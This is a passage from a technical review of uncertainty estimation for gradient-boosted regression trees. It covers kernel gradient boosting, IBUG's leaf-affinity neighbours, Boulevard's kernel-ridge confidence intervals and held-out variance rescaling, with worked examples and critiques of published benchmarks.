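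Ustimenko, Beliakov and Prokhorenkova (2022), in *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference*, prove that the predictions of one form of gradient boosting approach the posterior mean of a Gaussian process. This form minimizes squared error, applies shrinkage at each step, adds random noise to the choice of splits, and builds symmetric trees, which use the same split condition at every node of a level. Unlike the SGLB result, theirs bounds the remaining error after a finite number of trees, provided the learning rate is small enough and the split noise large enough.

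A Gaussian process needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. For one tree, if two inputs share a leaf, the kernel is n, the total number of training points, divided by the number of training points in that leaf. Otherwise it is zero. The full kernel averages this over all possible trees of the chosen depth, so it equals n times the shared-leaf weight in a very large forest with random splits.

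One boosted model gives only the posterior mean. To estimate the variance, Ustimenko and colleagues draw complete models from the posterior with a method called kernel gradient boosting (KGB):

1. Build a random function from trees with random splits and random leaf outputs.
2. Subtract its values at the training points from the outcomes, and add a little noise.
3. Train a boosted model on the result.
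4. Add the random function back to the boosted model's prediction.

Near training points, the boosted model cancels the random function, so different samples agree. In gaps between training points, nothing forces the model to cancel it, so the samples differ. This method does not help beyond the range of the data, because random trees are as flat there as fitted ones. CatBoost's *sample_gaussian_process* function draws ten samples by default, each with 100 random trees and 900 boosted ones.

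KGB's knowledge uncertainty ranked errors better than that of SGLB ensembles on nine of the ten regression data sets. The ratio rose from 9 to 31 on the power plant data and from 19 to 37 on the wine data, but fell from 56 to 35 on the naval data. However, the total uncertainty of a single SGLB model in the earlier experiments scored higher than KGB on eight of the ten data sets. These ratios are only roughly comparable because each measures how well a method ranks its own errors.

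KGB was also more accurate. A single KGB model had an RMSE of 4.36 on the concrete data, compared with 5.11 for SGLB. Much of this advantage may come from KGB's training on squared error. The SGLB figures closely match those of the earlier models, which Malinin and colleagues trained on the NLL, and standard boosting had already reached 4.46 in Duan and colleagues' experiments.

KGB's main limitation for prediction intervals is that the scale of its variance is arbitrary. Ustimenko and colleagues set the size of the random function and of the noise in advance, because fitting them would require a sum over all possible trees. This choice does not affect rankings, but an interval would need a separate estimate of the scale and of the noise at each x.

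Detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs is an indirect test of knowledge uncertainty. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* tests it directly. It pairs real inputs from 13 data sets with simulated outcomes, so the noise and the correct posterior are known. The best of the 17 methods it tests combine Gaussian processes with other techniques and contain no trees.

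In these simulations, the true data uncertainty and the true posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The corresponding estimates from CatBoost with posterior sampling had a correlation of 0.52, so the method mixed the two up only slightly. The correlation was 0.33 for NGBoost models trained separately on resampled data. It was 1.00 for the boosted model with a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, so that model's knowledge uncertainty added no information to the ranking.

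All the methods tracked the spread of the posterior better than the full expected error of their own predictions, because disagreement between models does not measure an error they share. The three models in the first example predict 10, 12 and 14, which average 12. If the best estimate from the same data were 15, that average would be off by 3, which would add 9 to the expected squared error but leave the knowledge uncertainty at 2.67.

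## IBUG: a distribution from the nearest neighbours of a boosted model

IBUG (instance-based uncertainty estimation for gradient-boosted regression trees), introduced by Brophy and Lowd, works with a boosted model already trained in the usual way, whereas NGBoost, PGBM and CatBoost ensembles each have their own training procedure. It uses the model's prediction as the centre of the predictive distribution and estimates the spread from the outcomes of similar training points.

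The IBUG package works with models from XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and scikit-learn. It returns a mean and a spread for each input. On request, it also returns the neighbours and their outcomes, so a user can see which past cases an interval is based on.

### Counting shared leaves

The affinity of two inputs is the number of trees in which they fall in the same leaf. For a new input x, the method has six steps:

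1. Compute the boosted model's prediction at x and use it as the mean.
2. Count the affinity between x and every training point.
3. Select the k training points with the highest affinity.
4. Compute the variance of their outcomes. If it is below a set minimum, use the minimum instead.
5. Rescale the variance with a factor or constant chosen on held-out data.
6. Output a distribution with this mean and variance, usually a normal one.

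We can illustrate this with the three trees built by hand for the six points if we treat their leaves as those of a boosted model. With the trees in the order A, C, B and a learning rate of 0.5, the boosted model predicts 7.1 at x = 5.

| Training point | Outcome | Affinity with x = 5 | Shared-leaf weight in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2/18 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4/18 |
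| 5 | 6 | 3 | 7/18 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 5/18 |

With k = 3, the neighbours are points 4, 5 and 6. Their outcomes of 6, 6 and 12 have a variance of 8, so before any rescaling the distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 2.8. Its mean is the boosted model's prediction of 7.1 rather than the neighbours' mean of 8, and its 90% interval runs from 2.4 to 11.7.

The result depends heavily on k. With k = 4, the neighbours also include point 3, whose outcome is 0, and the variance rises to 18. With k = 2, points 4 and 6 tie for second place. Choosing point 4 gives two outcomes of 6 and a variance of zero, while choosing point 6 gives a variance of 9. Brophy and Lowd's published algorithm sorts the points by affinity but has no rule for ties.

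IBUG has an advantage over NGBoost and PGBM because it estimates the spread from raw outcomes, which do not change during training. The other two methods use training residuals, which shrink as a model overfits. Overfitting can still affect IBUG somewhat, because the trees group points with similar residuals, so the outcomes of neighbours may be more alike than fresh outcomes at the same inputs would be.

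### What an equal count ignores

The shared-leaf weights of a forest would break the tie in favour of point 6, because it shares a leaf of only two points with x = 5. A plain count gives every shared leaf the same weight, which can matter a great deal in boosted models, whose trees are usually shallow. Brophy and Lowd found that LightGBM sometimes puts over half the data set in one leaf. Sharing such a leaf is weak evidence of similarity, but in a plain count, sharing two of them counts for more than sharing one leaf that holds five points.

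The count also weights every tree equally, although later trees tend to make smaller corrections. In the example, the three trees change the prediction at x = 5 by 1.75, 1.38 and −0.54. In a model with 2,000 trees, the first 100 may determine most of the prediction but contribute at most 5% of the maximum affinity. Many late trees fit residuals that are largely noise, so their leaves may group points that have little in common.

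Brophy and Lowd tested this indirectly while trying to speed up the method. They counted affinities in only some of the trees and compared three ways of choosing them. When they started from the last tree and worked backwards, they often needed all the trees to reach the best NLL. With randomly chosen trees, the NLL stopped improving once they used about 10% of them. When they started from the first tree, 5% or less was enough to match or beat the NLL from all the trees on the robot-arm, naval and wine data. The late trees thus seem to add little to the measure of similarity and may even harm it. Brophy and Lowd did not test weighting each tree by the size of its corrections, which would be a natural alternative.

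IBUG also shares a weakness with standard quantile forests. Its trees are trained only to predict the mean, so they can miss an input that changes only the noise. NGBoost and CatBoost's uncertainty models can detect such an input because they fit the variance directly.

### How much the affinities contribute

Brophy and Lowd tested whether affinity is a good way to choose neighbours by replacing it with Euclidean distance. They kept CatBoost's prediction as the mean and measured distance on only the 5, 10 or 20 inputs with the highest CatBoost importance. Affinity gave a significantly better CRPS on 10 of 22 data sets and a worse one on none.

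Affinity usually improved only slightly on Euclidean distance, however. On the concrete data, the CRPS was 1.85 with affinity and 1.87 with Euclidean distance. A conventional nearest-neighbour method, which takes the mean from the neighbours instead of a boosted model, scored 4.65, so most of the advantage over that method came from the boosted mean.

Brophy and Lowd also compared IBUG with BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which draws many sums of trees from a posterior distribution. IBUG was better on all 11 data sets, but the comparison may have been uneven. Brophy and Lowd say they limited both methods to 200 trees, yet IBUG's scores are identical to those from the main experiment, where it mostly used 2,000.

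### Choosing k and the minimum variance

Brophy and Lowd choose k by trying 17 values from 3 to 701 on held-out data and keeping the one with the best CRPS or NLL. This takes little more computation than trying a single value because the affinities do not depend on k. The algorithm sorts the training points by affinity once for each held-out input, then takes the first 3, the first 5 and so on.

Tuning for CRPS most often selected k = 3, the smallest value, on nine of the 22 data sets. With k = 3, the spread at each input is estimated from only three outcomes. On all nine data sets, the usual rescaling also multiplied the variance by a factor between 0.1 and 0.5, so the outcomes of even three neighbours were too spread out.

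The likely reason is that the true mean differs from neighbour to neighbour, which adds to the spread, as it does within the leaves of a quantile forest. Using fewer neighbours reduces this effect, and the factor removes some of the rest. Rhodes and colleagues' method largely avoids the problem because it uses the neighbours' errors instead of their outcomes.

A small k makes the variance estimate unreliable, even if the boosted mean is right, the neighbours' outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution as the new outcome, and the estimate is correct on average. Under these assumptions, an estimate from three neighbours is less than a tenth of the true variance about 10% of the time, and nominal 90% intervals contain only 76% of outcomes. With 31 neighbours, they contain 89%.

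The minimum variance is meant to prevent variance estimates that are far too small. It is the smallest nonzero variance among the held-out inputs for the chosen k. This rule can fail if a held-out input has neighbours with identical outcomes, because rounding error can make their computed variance slightly different from zero. On the California housing data, tuning for CRPS gave k = 7 and a most frequent minimum of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to offer any protection. Tuning for NLL gave k = 31 and a minimum of 0.063.

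### The comparison on 22 data sets

Brophy and Lowd compared IBUG with NGBoost, PGBM and CatBoost with uncertainty (CBU). They ran CBU as a virtual ensemble, which takes its members from a single model. They used 21 real data sets and one synthetic one, each with between 308 and 515,345 points. IBUG used CatBoost as its boosted model, and all the methods output normal distributions with rescaled variances.

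Each data set was divided into ten parts, and the methods were tested on each part after training on the other nine. One method counted as significantly better than another if a paired t-test on their ten scores showed a difference in its favour at the 5% level. The table shows wins, ties and losses for the method named first. IBUG+CBU is the average of the outputs of IBUG and CBU.

| Comparison | CRPS | NLL | Interval score | RMSE |
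|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBUG against NGBoost | 17-3-2 | 12-10-0 | 18-3-1 | 16-5-1 |
| IBUG against PGBM | 11-9-2 | 7-11-4 | 8-9-5 | 13-8-1 |
| IBUG against CBU | 9-5-8 | 5-11-6 | 4-8-10 | 6-16-0 |
| IBUG+CBU against CBU | 18-2-2 | 13-6-3 | 16-4-2 | 16-6-0 |
| IBUG+CBU against IBUG | 15-6-1 | 12-8-2 | 16-6-0 | 7-13-2 |

IBUG clearly beat NGBoost and was usually at least as good as PGBM. IBUG and CBU were nearly tied on CRPS. Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their points, so the ten scores are not independent and the tests probably find too many significant differences.

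The combination did best overall. Its RMSE was significantly lower than IBUG's on only seven data sets, while its CRPS was lower on 15, so much of its advantage over IBUG must come from a better spread. One reason may be that, before rescaling, the averaged spread is at least half of CBU's, however close together the outcomes of IBUG's neighbours are. The two methods also obtain their spreads in different ways, so their errors may partly cancel.

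Two of the data sets look unrealistically easy. With XGBoost as the boosted model, IBUG's CRPS was 0.85 for hourly bike rentals and 0.010 for the critical temperatures of superconductors. When Beltran-Velez and colleagues later tested IBUG with XGBoost on data from the same sources, its CRPS was 18.8 and 4.14, respectively. The two papers' results for the wine and power plant data are close.

A plausible explanation is that some inputs revealed the outcome. The public bike file includes separate counts of casual and registered riders, which add up to the total. Brophy and Lowd list 16 attributes for it, while Beltran-Velez and colleagues used 12 inputs. For the superconductors, Brophy and Lowd list 81 attributes but 82 inputs after preprocessing. All the methods had the same inputs, but the results on these two data sets are probably a poor guide to ordinary prediction problems. Both are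 also among the nine data sets where k = 3 was chosen most often.

### Why the ranking depends on the score

IBUG does worse against CBU when the score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. It won nine data sets and lost eight on CRPS, but won four and lost ten on the interval score. Less accurate predicted means cannot explain this, because IBUG's RMSE was never significantly higher than CBU's.

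The calculation with three neighbours probably explains this result. When the variance is estimated from three outcomes, the expected CRPS is only 6% higher than with the true variance. The expected NLL, however, is infinite unless a minimum variance is set, because the three outcomes are occasionally so close together that even a moderate error spans many standard deviations. For the same reason, tuning for NLL led to more neighbours. The most frequent choice was k = 3 on two data sets instead of nine, and on both the Facebook and the news data the most frequent k rose from 15 to 301.

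On the energy data, for example, where k was 3 under both scores, IBUG had a lower CRPS than CBU (0.143 compared with 0.196) but a higher NLL (1.64 compared with 0.41). The contrast was more extreme on the superconductor data, where replacing CatBoost with XGBoost reduced IBUG's CRPS from 0.153 to 0.010 but raised its NLL from 0.78 to 20.4 (standard error 23).

The calibration results support the same conclusion. With the models tuned for CRPS, the median gap between stated and observed probabilities over the 22 data sets was 8.9 percentage points for IBUG, 6.9 for PGBM, 4.1 for CBU and 3.6 for NGBoost. IBUG's gap averaged 11.5 points on the nine data sets where k was usually 3, and 6.5 on the others.

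CRPS has the opposite effect on NGBoost, which sometimes predicted enormous standard deviations. For an outcome at the centre of a normal distribution, the CRPS is 0.23σ, while the NLL grows only with the logarithm of σ. Increasing σ from 1 to a million therefore multiplies the CRPS by a million but adds only about 14 to the NLL.

NGBoost's mean CRPS on the California data was about 10¹¹, although its predictions were typically off by only about 0.5. The standard error was as large as the mean, as expected if one of the ten test parts contributed almost the whole sum. The same is true of the protein data, with a CRPS of 5,427 and a standard error of 5,409. On the wave-energy converter data, the problem affected every part, and the CRPS was about 571,000, compared with 2,349 for CBU.

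Each win counts once whatever its size, so such values do not directly distort the count. But some of IBUG's 17 wins over NGBoost reflect unstable fits and may be weak evidence about NGBoost with other settings. On the yacht data, for instance, NGBoost scored 1.18 here and 0.37 in the test by Beltran-Velez and colleagues. Brophy and Lowd tuned the methods separately for each score, and the versions of NGBoost tuned for NLL mostly had reasonable values. The NLL result of 12 wins and no losses is therefore better evidence for IBUG, despite fewer wins.

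### Fitting other distributions to the neighbours

The neighbours provide k outcomes at each input, so the user can fit a distribution of any shape to them after training. The user can keep the boosted mean and the rescaled variance and estimate only the remaining parameters, such as skewness, from the neighbours, or fit all the parameters to the neighbours by maximum likelihood. Kernel density estimation avoids a fixed shape by placing a small bump on each neighbour's outcome and adding the bumps up.

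Brophy and Lowd tried nine distributions, chose the one with the best NLL on held-out data and reported two successes. For wine quality, kernel density estimation reduced IBUG's NLL from 0.91 to 0.79, compared with 1.03 for CBU. In the other data set, from the medical expenditure survey MEPS, the outcome is how much people used their insurance. Replacing the normal distribution with a Weibull distribution, which can be strongly skewed, reduced IBUG's NLL from 3.79 to −6.89, compared with 3.70 for CBU.

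The improvement on MEPS is too large to accept as better forecasting without further checks. An average NLL of −6.89 corresponds to a typical density of about 1,000 at the observed outcome. A uniform distribution with that density would be only 0.001 wide. But IBUG's predictions had an RMSE of about 24, so the models could not predict most people's outcomes to the nearest thousandth.

Repeated values are a more likely explanation. Many people may have exactly the same outcome, for example zero. A Weibull density with a shape parameter below 1 rises without limit at its lower end. If that end is at a common value, each outcome there can lower the NLL enormously, although the distribution may describe the other outcomes no better. Brophy and Lowd do not say how often values repeat in this data set, and they give no CRPS for the Weibull version. The CRPS would be a useful check because it does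 not reward a high density at a single point.

The same caution applies to a lesser degree to wine quality, since the scores are whole numbers. Narrow bumps at the whole numbers improve the NLL, and even narrower ones would improve it further without making the forecast more informative. For such outcomes, it is better to score the probabilities of the possible values than a density.

A normal distribution also fits discrete outcomes poorly. In the Walmart sales forecasts of Beltran-Velez and colleagues, where many outcomes are zero, IBUG had the worst CRPS of all the methods (0.775), although its RMSE was lower than that of NGBoost with a Poisson distribution. Beltran-Velez and colleagues call IBUG a parametric method, so they probably used a normal distribution, which gives some probability to negative sales. Using the neighbours' outcomes directly would have avoided this, since many of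 those outcomes must have been zero.

### Prediction time

IBUG adds little to the training time, but for each prediction it has to go through the training points in every leaf that x falls into. Prediction therefore slows down as the data set grows, especially if the leaves are large. The geometric mean time per prediction over the data sets was 16 milliseconds, compared with 18 for PGBM, 0.6 for NGBoost and 0.01 for CBU.

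On the data set of 515,345 songs, IBUG took 0.6 seconds per prediction. At that rate, predicting a tenth of the songs one at a time would take more than eight hours, although the work is easy to divide among processors.

Counting affinities in only the first trees cuts the time by a factor of 10 to 100. Brophy and Lowd found that the NLL usually stayed stable until only 1% to 5% of the trees were left. On two data sets, about house prices and life expectancy, IBUG could match NGBoost's speed with an NLL at least as good as the other three methods'. The full model still supplies the mean, so using fewer trees for the affinities does not make the point prediction less accurate.

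### Later tests

In Koemen's benchmark, IBUG and CatBoost with uncertainty also performed about equally well. IBUG had a CRPS skill of 0.679 and an average rank of 5.9, compared with 0.666 and 6.1 for CatBoost, and a difference in average rank had to be at least 3.6 to be significant. IBUG did better than NGBoost but worse than boosted quantile regression and the tree-based diffusion models.

The coverage of IBUG's 95% intervals was off by 6.0 percentage points on average. As with NGBoost, an average error above 5 points means that some intervals must have been too narrow, as expected with few neighbours. On these mostly small data sets, training IBUG took about 1 second and producing all the forecasts took 3 seconds, far less than Treeffuser needed.

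Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested IBUG on nine data sets with a single outcome. It had a lower CRPS than NGBoost on six of the seven where both ran successfully, but Treeffuser was better on all nine. IBUG did especially badly at predicting how often people share news articles. Its CRPS was 3,890, compared with 1,980 for distributional forests, which do not assume a normal distribution.

*Embracing Uncertainty Flexibility* (Bohoran, Kampaktsis and colleagues, 2024) applies IBUG to a very small medical dataset. The task was to predict the volume of the heart's right ventricle from ultrasound measurements, with magnetic resonance imaging as the reference. The dataset had 100 points, from 50 patients each measured at two moments of the heartbeat. In five-fold cross-validation, IBUG with CatBoost did better than the three other methods tested.

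| Method | CRPS | NLL | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBUG | 15.4 | 4.75 | 26.3 |
| CBU | 19.5 | 5.78 | 30.1 |
| PGBM | 20.8 | 6.14 | 31.3 |
| NGBoost | 22.2 | 7.57 | 32.3 |

IBUG's CRPS and NLL in this table are averages over nine distribution shapes, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. With a normal distribution alone, its NLL was 5.10, still the lowest of the four. IBUG's CRPS was 21% lower than CBU's, but part of that improvement comes from a more accurate mean, since its RMSE was also 13% lower.

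With 80 training points, the final model used only five neighbours. Some of these may have been measurements of the same patient at the other time point. Bohoran and colleagues do not state whether they kept each patient's two measurements in the same fold. If they did not, the test was easier than predicting for a new patient. The researchers report that the point predictions overfitted and call for a study with more patients.

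### Which uncertainty the neighbours measure

Brophy and Lowd consider the method best suited to data uncertainty, because the neighbours show the range of outcomes to expect for similar inputs, although tuning on held-out data brings in some knowledge uncertainty. Bohoran and colleagues say their estimates include both kinds.

This is true only on average. If the boosted model makes large errors on held-out data, rescaling will widen the intervals, but it applies the same factor or constant at every input, so it cannot widen them more where the model lacks knowledge. Affinity might help, since a low value means that even the nearest training points fall in different leaves from x in many trees. But IBUG uses affinity only to rank the points, so a neighbour that shares 1,900 of 2,000 leaves with x counts the same as one that shares 300, as long as both are among the k nearest. Even if IBUG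 kept the affinities, they would not reveal an input beyond the range of the data, because x = 50 has the same affinities as x = 6.

The spread of the neighbours' outcomes also does not measure how accurately the model has estimated the mean, so it cannot give a confidence interval for the mean.

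## Confidence intervals for boosted trees through kernel regression

The theory behind confidence intervals for random forests relies on each tree depending only on its own subsample and random choices. In boosting, each tree fits the residuals left by the earlier trees, so a change in one outcome affects every tree that follows. Ordinary boosting also has no natural end point, so the prediction depends on when someone stops it.

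In *Boulevard*, Zhou and Hooker (2018) avoid both problems by averaging the trees instead of summing them. To their knowledge, this was the first form of gradient boosting with a proven limiting distribution for its predictions. Fang and colleagues later improved the method and used it to build confidence and prediction intervals.

### Averaging instead of adding

As in ordinary boosting, each new Boulevard tree fits the current residuals. After b trees, the prediction is

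$$\hat f_b(x)=\frac{\lambda}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}t_j(x),$$

where t_j(x) is the output of tree j and λ is a learning rate between 0 and 1.

Suppose every outcome is 10 and λ is almost 1. The first tree outputs 10, which leaves no residual, so the second tree outputs 0 and the average falls to 5. The third tree and every later one fit the remaining residual of 5, so the average stays at 5, half the true value. In general, the average converges to λ/(1 + λ) times the signal, so the last step is to multiply the predictions by (1 + λ)/λ.

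Real trees also smooth the residuals. Let k(x) be the vector of shared-leaf weights at x, averaged over all the trees that the procedure might grow, and let K be the matrix whose i-th row is k(x_i). If the leaves do not depend on the residuals, an average tree turns a vector of residuals z into the fitted values Kz. The model therefore settles when its fitted values satisfy

$$\hat y=\lambda K(y-\hat y),$$

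and solving this equation gives the prediction at any input:

$$\hat f(x)=k(x)^\top\big(\tfrac1\lambda I+K\big)^{-1}y .$$

This is kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts from the similarity between inputs and shrinks its predictions towards zero. The kernel is the shared-leaf weight, similar to the one in Ustimenko and colleagues' Gaussian process result. A forest of the same trees would predict k(x)ᵀy. The inverse matrix appears because boosted trees fit residuals instead of outcomes.

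Zhou and Hooker compared Boulevard with this formula on 20 simulated data sets of 200 points. After 100 trees, the two sets of predictions were almost identical. On simulated data with 5,000 points, Boulevard was about as accurate as a random forest and slightly less accurate than ordinary boosting.

### Dropout and parallel trees

Boulevard has to at least double its predictions at the end, and this also doubles their errors. Fang and colleagues propose two versions that need less rescaling or none.

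One version uses dropout. The algorithm leaves out each earlier tree with probability p when it computes the residuals, but still divides the sum of the remaining trees by b. This leaves more of the outcome for each new tree to fit. With q = 1 − p, the model recovers a fraction λ/(1 + λq) of the signal.

The dropout rate p moves the model between boosting and a random forest. At p = 0, the model is ordinary Boulevard. As p approaches 1, with λ = 1, the trees fit the outcomes directly and the model becomes a random forest, although it draws subsamples without replacement and considers every input at each split.

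The other version grows m trees in parallel in each round, one per column. Each tree fits what the averages of the other columns leave unexplained, and the prediction is the sum of all the column averages. With two columns and a true value of 10, each column could settle on 5, which is what the other leaves unexplained. The two add up to 10, so the prediction needs no rescaling. With a single column, this version is also a forest.

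| Model | Weights on the training outcomes | Share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | $k^\top$ | all |
| Boulevard | $k^\top(\tfrac1\lambda I+K)^{-1}$ | λ/(1 + λ) |
| Dropout | $k^\top(\tfrac1\lambda I+qK)^{-1}$ | λ/(1 + λq) |
| Parallel | $m\,k^\top(I+(m-1)K)^{-1}$ | all |

Fang and colleagues state that, compared with Boulevard, dropout reduces the variance by a factor of up to 4 and parallel training by a factor of at least 4. These figures are doubtful because they are based only on the rescaling, with the weight vectors of all the versions taken to be equally long. The paper proves only that their lengths shrink at the same rate. If every tree had the same leaves, all the versions would predict the same leaf means after rescaling, so neither dropout nor parallel training would reduce the variance.

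In their accuracy tests on nine data sets, no method was best on all of them, but XGBoost was consistently strong. Neither new version consistently beat the other, and the parallel one was sometimes unstable. All the ensembles had 500 trees, so the parallel version had few rounds to converge. On the abalone data, it built 16 trees per round and so had only 31 rounds.

### From weights to intervals

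The parallel version's prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, r(x)·y, with the weights

$$r(x)^\top=m\,k(x)^\top\big(I+(m-1)K\big)^{-1}.$$

Each outcome is a true mean plus noise, so the prediction also has two parts:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_i r_i(x)\,f(x_i)+\sum_i r_i(x)\,\varepsilon_i .$$

The first part is what the model would predict from noise-free data, and its distance from f(x) is the bias. If the noise terms are independent with standard deviation σ, and the weights do not depend on them, the second part has variance σ²Σr_i². Its standard deviation is σ‖r(x)‖, where ‖r(x)‖ is the length of the weight vector. The central limit theorem of Fang and colleagues gives conditions under which the bias becomes negligible compared with this standard error and the weighted noise becomes normal. The 95% confidence interval is then

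$$\hat f(x)\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma\,\|r(x)\| .$$

A new outcome has its own noise, independent of the training data, which adds σ² to the variance. The 95% prediction interval is therefore

$$\hat f(x)\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+\|r(x)\|^2} .$$

The estimate σ̂ is the root-mean-square error on held-out data. It tends to be slightly too large because it includes error in the predicted mean as well as noise.

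For an example, take the three trees built by hand for the six points, suppose that the procedure grows each of them equally often, and let m = 2. The weights at x = 5 are as follows:

| Training point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Weight in the forest | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Weight with m = 2 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

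The prediction is 7.1 and the weight vector has length 0.58, compared with 7 and 0.54 for the forest. If σ is 3, the standard error is 1.8, the confidence interval is 7.1 ± 3.4 and the prediction interval is 7.1 ± 6.8. A larger m makes the model follow the data more closely. With very many trees per round, the prediction at x = 5 would approach 6, the outcome observed there, and the length of the weight vector would approach 1.

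In the dropout version, the final rescaling should multiply only the standard error by (1 + λq)/λ, leaving the noise in the new outcome unchanged. The formula in the paper's main text multiplies both, which contradicts the derivation in the appendix. With λ = 0.6 and q = 0.7, the values in the main coverage experiment, the interval could be up to 2.4 times too wide before any adjustment.

Computing the weights exactly requires inverting a matrix with one row for each of the n training points, which takes time proportional to n³. Fang and colleagues use the Nyström method, which approximates K from a sample of s training points. Setup then takes time proportional to ns², and each new interval takes time proportional to s².

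### What the intervals assume

Both intervals use a single σ for all inputs. If the noise level varies, as in Kanazawa's simulation, the prediction intervals are too wide where there is little noise and too narrow where there is a lot.

The theory also requires every tree's splits to be independent of the training outcomes. This is stricter than honesty in forests, where the same outcome can help choose the splits in one tree and set the leaf values in another. Ordinary boosting violates the condition because it chooses splits that fit the residuals. Solutions include choosing the splits at random, taking them from a forest grown on separate data, and recomputing the leaf values on separate data after training.

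Zhou and Hooker point out that their results do not cover uncertainty about the tree structures. The formula σ‖r(x)‖ holds only for fixed splits, so it leaves out the variation from choosing them, which can be large, as the instability of single trees shows.

From some round onwards, the tree structures must also come from a fixed distribution. Zhou and Hooker suggest that this may happen by itself once the predictions settle, but they have not proved that it always does. Their alternative is a "tail snapshot", in which the algorithm stops adapting the splits when the training error is low enough and draws all later tree structures from the distribution it has reached.

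As with quantile forests, the leaves must become narrow in every direction while the number of points in each leaf grows. Standard trees do not guarantee this, since they may never split on an irrelevant input. Meeting this condition also requires far more data when there are many inputs. With d inputs, the leaf diameter has to shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/(d+1)), and the standard error shrinks like the square root of that rate. With ten inputs, halving the standard error would take about 4 million times as much data.

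Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, avoid this problem by using models that add up a separate curve for each input. The standard error of each curve shrinks like n^(−1/3) however many inputs there are, so eight times as much data halves it. Their method also works with histogram bins, usually at most a few hundred per input, so the time needed to compute an interval does not grow with the data set. However, such a model cannot represent interactions, so if the effect of one input depends on another, the intervals can narrow around the wrong function.

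The published proof for the parallel version also has a gap. It expands the inverse matrix as a power series in (m − 1)K to show that distant training points have negligible weight, but the rows of K sum to about 1, so the series diverges when m is greater than 2. The conclusion may still be true, because there are other ways to bound the inverse.

### Measured coverage

To test whether Boulevard's predictions are normally distributed, Zhou and Hooker trained it on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 points each. At ten test points, a standard test could not distinguish the predictions from a normal distribution. Normality does not rule out bias, however, and in a related experiment they found systematic bias, which they attribute to small samples and to test points near the edge of the data.

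Fang and colleagues measured coverage for the dropout version on a simulated function of several inputs. They trained 30 models of 200 trees each and checked the intervals at 100 test points. They computed the share of test points covered by each model's intervals and the share of models whose intervals covered each test point. They also tested reproduction intervals, which are √2 times as wide as confidence intervals and should contain the prediction of a model retrained on new data.

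The prediction intervals reached the intended coverage after an adjustment on held-out data. The confidence intervals reached it on average over the test points but not at individual points, although the central limit theorem implies coverage at each input. Bias is a natural explanation for these misses.

The reproduction intervals' coverage was also too low. Bias cannot explain this, because two models trained in the same way have the same bias, so the standard errors were probably too small. Variation in the tree structures is one possible reason.

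For comparison, Fang and colleagues used conformal prediction intervals, which take their width from errors on held-out data and in this case had the same width at every input. The kernel-based intervals vary in width, which the researchers say helps users identify hard cases. But with a constant σ, the width depends only on ‖r(x)‖, so wider intervals indicate fewer similar training points rather than noisier outcomes. The effect is also small, since raising ‖r(x)‖ from 0.1 to 0.3 widens the prediction interval by only 4%. Conformal intervals can also vary in width. *LoBoost* (2026), for example, adapts them to groups of inputs defined by the boosted model's leaves.

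Fang and colleagues recommend adjusting the prediction intervals with the same held-out data they use to estimate σ. The algorithm counts how many held-out outcomes fall inside their intervals, then widens or narrows the intervals until the intended share falls inside. Without this step, coverage depends on the settings, and in their plots it was too low at some dropout rates and too high at others.

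The adjustment cannot do the same for confidence intervals, because nobody observes the true mean. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 0.3 and the prediction is 0.9 too high. The held-out errors would give a σ̂ of about 3.1, and the prediction interval would contain 95% of new outcomes, so the algorithm would leave that interval unchanged. The 95% confidence interval, however, would contain the true mean only 17% of the time.

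## Correcting the estimates on held-out data: variance rescaling and conformal intervals

Fang and colleagues' adjustment on held-out data also works for prediction intervals from other methods. Outcomes not used in training show whether the intervals are too wide or too narrow. The simplest correction rescales the predicted variance. Conformal methods use the held-out errors to set the interval itself, and most guarantee a minimum coverage.

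### Rescaling the predicted variance

Brophy and Lowd correct every predicted variance σ² by either multiplying it by a factor γ or adding a constant δ. They try a range of values for each and keep the single change that gives the best score on held-out data.

For a normal distribution scored by NLL, the best factor for scaling the predicted variances is the average of the squared errors, each divided by its predicted variance. In Meng and colleagues' forest for work functions, the errors divided by the predicted standard deviations had a standard deviation of 0.676, so the best factor would be about 0.676², or 0.46. Adding a constant to the variances hardly changes the large ones but raises those near zero, which helps if a few predictions are far too confident.

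Brophy and Lowd compared each method with and without the correction on their 22 data sets, using the same significance test as before. The table shows the number of data sets on which the correction improved the score, made no significant difference, or worsened it.

| Method | CRPS: better / no difference / worse | NLL: better / no difference / worse |
|---|---|---|
| NGBoost | 9 / 13 / 0 | 1 / 21 / 0 |
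| PGBM | 13 / 9 / 0 | 11 / 11 / 0 |
| CatBoost with uncertainty (CBU) | 17 / 5 / 0 | 11 / 11 / 0 |
| IBUG | 13 / 9 / 0 | 5 / 17 / 0 |

CBU gained most, and the table understates its gain. Its average NLL fell from 684 to 2.77 on the concrete data and from 578 to 1.03 on the wine data, but both results are probably classed as "no difference" in the table because the uncorrected averages had standard errors of 358 and 428. A few extremely overconfident predictions must have caused the high uncorrected averages. This is consistent with the corrections chosen when tuning for CRPS, where CBU usually needed an added constant on 18 of the 22 data sets. One reason may be that Brophy and Lowd chose CBU's other settings for the accuracy of its mean, whereas they used a probabilistic score to decide when to stop training NGBoost.

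The correction is not risk-free on small data sets. IBUG's average NLL rose slightly on the concrete, energy and yacht data, although not significantly.

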